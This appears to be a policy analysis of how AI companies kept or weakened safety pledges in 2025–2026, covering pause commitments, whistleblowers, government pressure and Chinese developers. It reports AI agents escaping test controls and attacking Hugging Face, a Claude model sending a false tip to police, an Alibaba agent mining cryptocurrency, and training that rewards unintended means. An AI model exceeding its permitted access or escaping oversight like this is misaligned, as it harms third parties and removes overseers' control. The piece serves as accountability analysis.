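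Outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack in stages, with each source adding something the last had left out. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in July 2026 and told OpenAI. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI published in late August. An internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. After the alarm, the staff on call decided to let the test continue. OpenAI conceded that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

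Leaked emails then showed that two employees had told top executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that 20 Democratic members of Congress later complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter. A company can disclose what its models did and still omit the warnings that its managers ignored.

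In a November complaint, the California Attorney General stated that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Legal pressure brought out that total, which no leak or company report had given the public, and this is a good argument for subpoenas. The Attorney General also accuses the company of withholding details of the full set of incidents.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

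Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, since the police had apparently not connected the tip to an AI model and might never have. But the company was also about to sell shares to the public, so its lawyers had reason to want bad news out first. The delay is still worrying, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and incidents will go unnoticed more often as models do more work unattended.

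Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Outsiders cannot check statements this general as easily as they could check whether a test is missing. Both men gave up well-paid jobs, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than a critic's blog post, though sincere people can be mistaken. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan AI safety bill in the Senate.

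OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, shortly afterwards. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Constantin reported that the company also checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in chats with a researcher at an outside safety group.

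Outsiders cannot yet tell which account of the October firings is right, and similar disputes often stay unresolved. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies. Whoever is right about the October firings, they may well deter other employees from speaking up. SB 53 would be little help to someone in Korbak's position, because its list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include METR or any other outside safety group.

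### The shortage of Chinese cases

Comparable stories about Chinese developers are rare. In October 2024, rumours in online chat groups led ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to confirm that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for interfering with a model's training. In January 2025 Wiz, a security company based in New York, found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database full of users' conversations. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. That July, someone claiming to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted anonymously on GitHub, an American site, accusing colleagues of passing off other companies' work as their own. Huawei's laboratory had already denied copying a rival's model.

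The closest match to the American incidents came from Alibaba. In a paper posted at the end of 2025, researchers connected to the company reported that an agent they were training had tried to mine cryptocurrency and connect to an outside computer without being instructed to. American news sites noticed the paper only in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese competitors about how its models misbehave.

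None of these cases involved a promise from one of the group pledges, and none began with a named employee talking to a Chinese newspaper. The institute also found no clear whistleblowing channel at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The companies may have internal channels that they do not publicise, but employees in China also remember Li Wenliang, the doctor whom Wuhan police reprimanded in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new virus. Investigators from Beijing declared the reprimand improper only after he had died of Covid-19.

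The short list is poor evidence of good behaviour. Suppose developers in each of two countries hide ten serious failures in a year, and each failure has a 60% chance of becoming public in Country A and a 5% chance in Country B, independently of the others. The chance of a year without any scandal would be about 1 in 10,000 in Country A and 60% in Country B. A quiet year in Country B is therefore almost no evidence that nothing went wrong.

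Chinese developers may really have had fewer incidents of this kind, though newspaper archives are not enough to tell. Their best models are some months behind, and a less capable agent is less likely to break out of a test.

### Foreign reporters and people who change jobs

The study of Russian companies found that foreign newspapers can partly replace domestic ones. The story of OpenAI's ignored warnings appeared in Singapore the next morning, in the Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). On the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) summarised the story at length and included OpenAI's reply. Chinese readers can therefore learn a good deal about promises broken by AI companies in San Francisco.

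News about Chinese AI companies reaches other countries less easily. In 2020 China expelled many of the American journalists working for *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, after the US government limited the number of staff at Chinese state media in the United States. Foreign outlets still publish stories from inside Chinese AI companies, but their sources risk prosecution. Security researchers such as those at Wiz face less danger because they can work from abroad, but they find exposed databases and weak models rather than skipped tests or overruled safety teams.

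Employees also take what they know with them when they change jobs. California refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so researchers often move between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Rivals therefore probably hear about a broken promise well before the public does. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year. Chinese law allows such restrictions for up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

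Leaving the country can be harder still. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. A researcher who moves from Hangzhou to Singapore or Paris can speak to reporters more freely, but she still has to consider her old confidentiality agreement and any relatives in China.

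## Case histories: pledges under pressure from governments and rivals

Court rulings, leaks and company documents make it possible to trace several promises from when a company made them to when pressure from competitors or a government made them hard to keep. Most of the companies are American.

### Rivals and the promises to pause

Between September 2023 and February 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each published a safety framework that promised, in some form, to stop work on a model that became too dangerous. All four have since weakened that promise, according to the Future of Life Institute.

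| Company | Earlier promise | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training of more powerful models if safety procedures cannot keep up | 2026: delay in two situations that depend on rivals; otherwise "strongly consider" pausing |
| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing a model if its risk is still "critical" after safeguards | 2025: halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards; may relax requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without such safeguards |
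| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or release on hold, or take other precautions, if a model nears a danger level before safeguards are ready | 2025: safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's own may depend on what others do |
| Meta | 2025: stop development if a model poses a critical risk that Meta cannot reduce | By mid-2026: a more detailed framework that the institute counts as a weaker promise |

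The earliest wording was firm but sometimes indirect. Anthropic originally wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safeguards fall behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* stated plainly that only models scoring "high" or below could be developed further.

Anthropic feared falling behind its rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise before it had been tested. Announcing the change in February, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons. First, its thresholds were ambiguous, since its models passed most quick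 tests of biological knowledge but a long laboratory trial did not settle whether they were dangerous. Second, US policy had shifted towards competitiveness. Third, the strictest security standard it might have needed was "currently not possible", according to the research organisation RAND. Semafor reported that the chief executive of Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar worries about slowing down alone.

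Anthropic's new policy promises a delay if the company has a clear lead over all its competitors. It also promises a delay if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and this delay would last until Anthropic's own protections are at least as good. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not meet that definition, but Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections for such a model.

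Anthropic lost some trust over the retreat but apparently little else. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Three months later, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Outsiders know exactly what changed because Anthropic publishes each version of the policy with a list of changes. It had revised the policy four more times by July, once to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

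OpenAI kept more of its promise. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly, judge that it will not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause when it appeared.

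Meta's original promise implicitly depended on what its rivals released. Its thresholds covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would arguably fall outside them.

The index's reviewers called these changes a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The charge is best documented for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the only two companies the institute asks to reverse course in its recommendations.

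### Weaker, or only more honest?

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, defend the change as the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have put it behind less careful rivals. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause when the time came to pause. The third option, which it chose, was to admit that it would not pause alone. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they would rather a company be honest about its limits than make a promise it won't keep.

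This defence relies largely on the escape clause. A footnote in the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pledge had therefore been conditional for some time. Many people nevertheless believed it was binding, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct them.

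The old pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive not to examine its models too closely, and to conclude that a model had not quite crossed a threshold, because crossing one would require the company to pause.

But the new wording is weaker when nobody knows how careful the rivals are. The old policy required Anthropic to keep its safeguards unless it could show that a competitor lacked them, whereas the new one lets it proceed unless it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Such evidence is hard to get. If Anthropic needs it for four rivals and has an independent 80% chance of getting it for each, its chance of getting it for all four is 41%. If one of the four is secretive and the chance for that one is only 20%, the overall chance falls to 10%.

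An American company's conditional promise can therefore depend on how much outsiders can verify about rivals in Hangzhou or Beijing. OpenAI's clause is better designed because its safeguards stay in place when it is unclear what rivals are doing.

How much Anthropic's change matters depends on who was relying on the old promise. Someone who never believed it loses nothing and now has a more accurate description of what the company will do. But a competitor that would have slowed down because it expected Anthropic to pause no longer has that reason to slow down.

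### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic also promised not to let anyone, including military customers, use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, though no law required either limit. These were narrow exceptions to a growing military business. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic among several companies that once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

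Anthropic's $200 million deal with the Department of Defense fell apart over the department's demand for unrestricted access, according to SupplyChainBrain. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk, MeriTalk reported. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the government used two separate procurement statutes to do this, so the company had to fight in two courts.

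Anthropic kept its limits and sued in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily suspended one designation. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other while the case continued, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and agreed to hear the case quickly (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)).

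Lin ruled in late August that the designation before her was unlawful. She wrote that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also noted that the Pentagon kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. The Washington case was still pending, and the Pentagon was moving to other suppliers anyway.

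The lost deal was worth roughly one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The designation threatened far more because business partners were rethinking their contracts, according to the company's court arguments reported in Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026). But investors valued Anthropic very highly in May, while one designation was still in force, so they evidently thought the company could survive the dispute.

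Outsiders know a great deal about this case because both sides had to argue it before judges. It is good evidence that an American company can keep a promise its government dislikes, at least when the company is rich and a court rules in its favour. Lin objected to the government punishing a critic, but her reasoning does not oblige the Pentagon to buy from a company whose terms it rejects. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have given in before a judge could rule.

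### Two models withdrawn on government orders

In June 2026 the same administration restrained Anthropic, though no pledge required it to. In an executive order that month, it asked companies for voluntary access to their top models up to 30 days before release and stated that the order created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the forced withdrawal and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 as licensing in practice.

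Anthropic complied, and customers got the models back on 1 July. The direct cost was 19 days of sales of its best products. Users could see that the models were gone, but outsiders know much less about how the government makes such decisions. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

Anthropic deserves neither credit nor blame for this withdrawal. It shows that the American government can take a frontier model off the market faster than any board or auditor has done. But outsiders should be careful about relying on that power. Anthropic was suing the administration at the time, and without published reasons, outsiders cannot rule out that the dispute influenced the decision. A foreign customer that lost access would have had little reason to see the withdrawal as a safety measure.

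### Chinese companies and their regulators

In China, institutions close to the state bring companies together to make pledges. They include the industry alliance behind the 2024 commitments and the newer China AI Safety and Development Association, which released the expanded version in July 2025. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the ministry think tank CAICT. An official of China's main planning agency has confirmed that the government backs it. AI Frontiers found that it had no staff or budget of its own and worked mainly on diplomacy. A company that declined to sign would be turning down people who have influence with its regulator.

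Regulators have repeatedly changed what Chinese AI companies do, but most of the known cases involve rules and requests that have little to do with the pledges.

Baidu, an early example, unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, once regulators had approved it. Baidu lost more than five months in a fast-moving market, and outsiders know about the delay because both dates were public.

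In June 2025 Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot AI disabled features that could answer photographed questions while millions of students sat the national university entrance exam. Bloomberg reported this after students noticed the features had stopped working. It is not publicly known whether officials ordered this or the companies anticipated an order. Each company lost little because its competitors stopped at the same time, so users had no alternative to switch to. American companies say they need this kind of coordination before they can pause.

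Officials have also used their influence for purposes other than safety. The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems with those chips delayed the model. If the report is right, a delay at a Chinese developer can result from industrial policy, so outsiders should not assume that it was a safety precaution.

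No Chinese AI company is known to have refused an official request on safety grounds. The best-known case of a Chinese technology company going against its regulators' wishes is that of the ride-hailing company Didi, which listed its shares in New York in June 2021 although officials had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days, officials began a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi later left the New York exchange, and in 2022 it accepted a fine of about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws. Its managers had no realistic option of going to court, as Anthropic did.

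A company could have refused an official without outsiders hearing of it, since neither would gain from publicity. But a Chinese developer that wanted to keep a safety promise against the state's wishes would have good reason to expect treatment like Didi's.

On an optimistic reading of this record, state backing makes a pledge firmer because officials can check what a company does and stop all its domestic rivals at once, which removes the usual excuse for breaking a promise to pause. Earlier pledges by the alliance also became binding rules.

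A pledge backed by the state may be only as firm as current policy. In August 2025 China's State Council set a target for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027, and AI Frontiers judged frontier safety to be a lower priority than development and growth. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that a developer of highly advanced AI that deferred entirely to government guidance would be showing "complete passivity". Such a company would have no position of its own if policy changed.

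The first reading fits promises that match existing policy, such as labelling AI-generated content. The second seems more likely for a promise to stop work on a leading model, because the state wants the model. Nobody outside China has seen a company's promise conflict with what the state wants, so this judgement is based on incentives rather than any company's record. American policy is no more permanent, as the revocation of Biden's executive order showed, but an American company has won a case against the government over a promise it wanted to keep.

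### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and to keep them in place during development. That promise came under pressure in the summer of 2026 with its next model, Astra. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

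OpenAI's own posts give the following sequence.

| Date | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools, then restored them one by one |
| After the attack | A two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and paused work on Astra that fell short of new security rules |
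| 18 August | Its largest planned training run was on hold; smaller runs and some Astra work continued |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, but its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | It released Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which is more accurate than "pause" because some Astra training continued throughout, under stricter controls. OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" only if those controls already amounted to the safeguards the framework required, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, thought the slowdown broadly fitted the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

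OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to revise the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, when Astra might already have reached that level, the company still described the revision as future work.

OpenAI said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The known effects are extra computing for monitoring and a few weeks of delay. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which announced Astra's release, appeared 27 days after the first warning. These sacrifices are real in such a competitive industry, but small compared with what a pause pledge could require.

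Nearly everything outsiders know about the pause comes from OpenAI. A White House official confirmed to Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The release date is public, but no outside body has published evidence that the training runs stopped when OpenAI said they did. METR's review was about the break-ins, not the pause.

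The best sign that OpenAI took its promise seriously is that it rated Astra Critical. Its own staff chose the rating and could have avoided the extra requirements by choosing High instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence for the rating, including two previously unknown software flaws that Astra found and exploited during a test. A sceptic could answer that a Critical rating also advertises the model's capabilities, and that a company whose agents had just attacked a third party's servers would have tightened its security even without a pledge.

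Anthropic's conduct supports the sceptic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. The company had dropped its general pause pledge in February, and none of its remaining commitments clearly required the pause. Two companies with very different promises did much the same thing in the same summer, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than the wording of the pledges. OpenAI also lost less ground than it might have feared, because one of its main competitors had slowed down too.

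### Which cases become known

These cases are a poor sample of promises under pressure, because a promise quietly kept or broken leaves little trace. Suppose that 20 promises come under pressure and companies keep half of them. In a country where eight of the ten breaches leak and companies publicise only two of the promises they kept, they would appear to break 80% of their promises. In a country where breaches rarely leak and companies advertise their good conduct, companies that behaved the same way could appear to keep 80%.

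The American cases also overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI appear in nearly all of them, most of the events happened within a few months of 2026, and one series of break-ins led to both companies' pauses. So these cases cannot support a general rule about American companies, let alone a comparison with Chinese ones. All of the voluntary delays were short. No company is known to have held back a finished frontier model for a year while its rivals moved ahead, so the histories offer little evidence of what any company would do in that situation.

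### Proposals for joint limits

After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government in a letter to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release, an idea Rubio-Licht traces to a July essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

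On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. AI companies would agree on a limit to how far their models may exceed human ability, pass it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, and then set a new one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

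A joint limit would remove the main difficulty with conditional pledges, which is that Anthropic currently has to judge for itself whether each competitor is careful enough. Everyone would instead stop at the same measured point.

OpenAI's suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so under a limit, companies would agree not to go below a set figure without proving their safeguards. Perplexity is a single number that a company could measure without waiting months for a laboratory trial.

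Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text.

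That last objection is serious because OpenAI and Anthropic both identified their reinforcement learning as a source of the summer's break-ins. Such training can reward a model for reaching a goal by means its developers never intended. A limit that drove companies to rely on it more could make models more dangerous in practice even if they appeared safer by the chosen measure. A mixed measure that included tests of hacking or biology would be harder to evade, but companies would have more to argue about when they set the limit.

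American companies would also need to know that such an agreement was legal, because a pending claim alleges that several of them unlawfully agreed to slow down. Anthropic's call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" lists lawfulness first. The best Chinese models are still some months behind, so a limit set near the American frontier would not bind Chinese developers until they caught up. The American companies therefore have a few months to show that a joint limit works before its success depends on developers in Hangzhou and Beijing.
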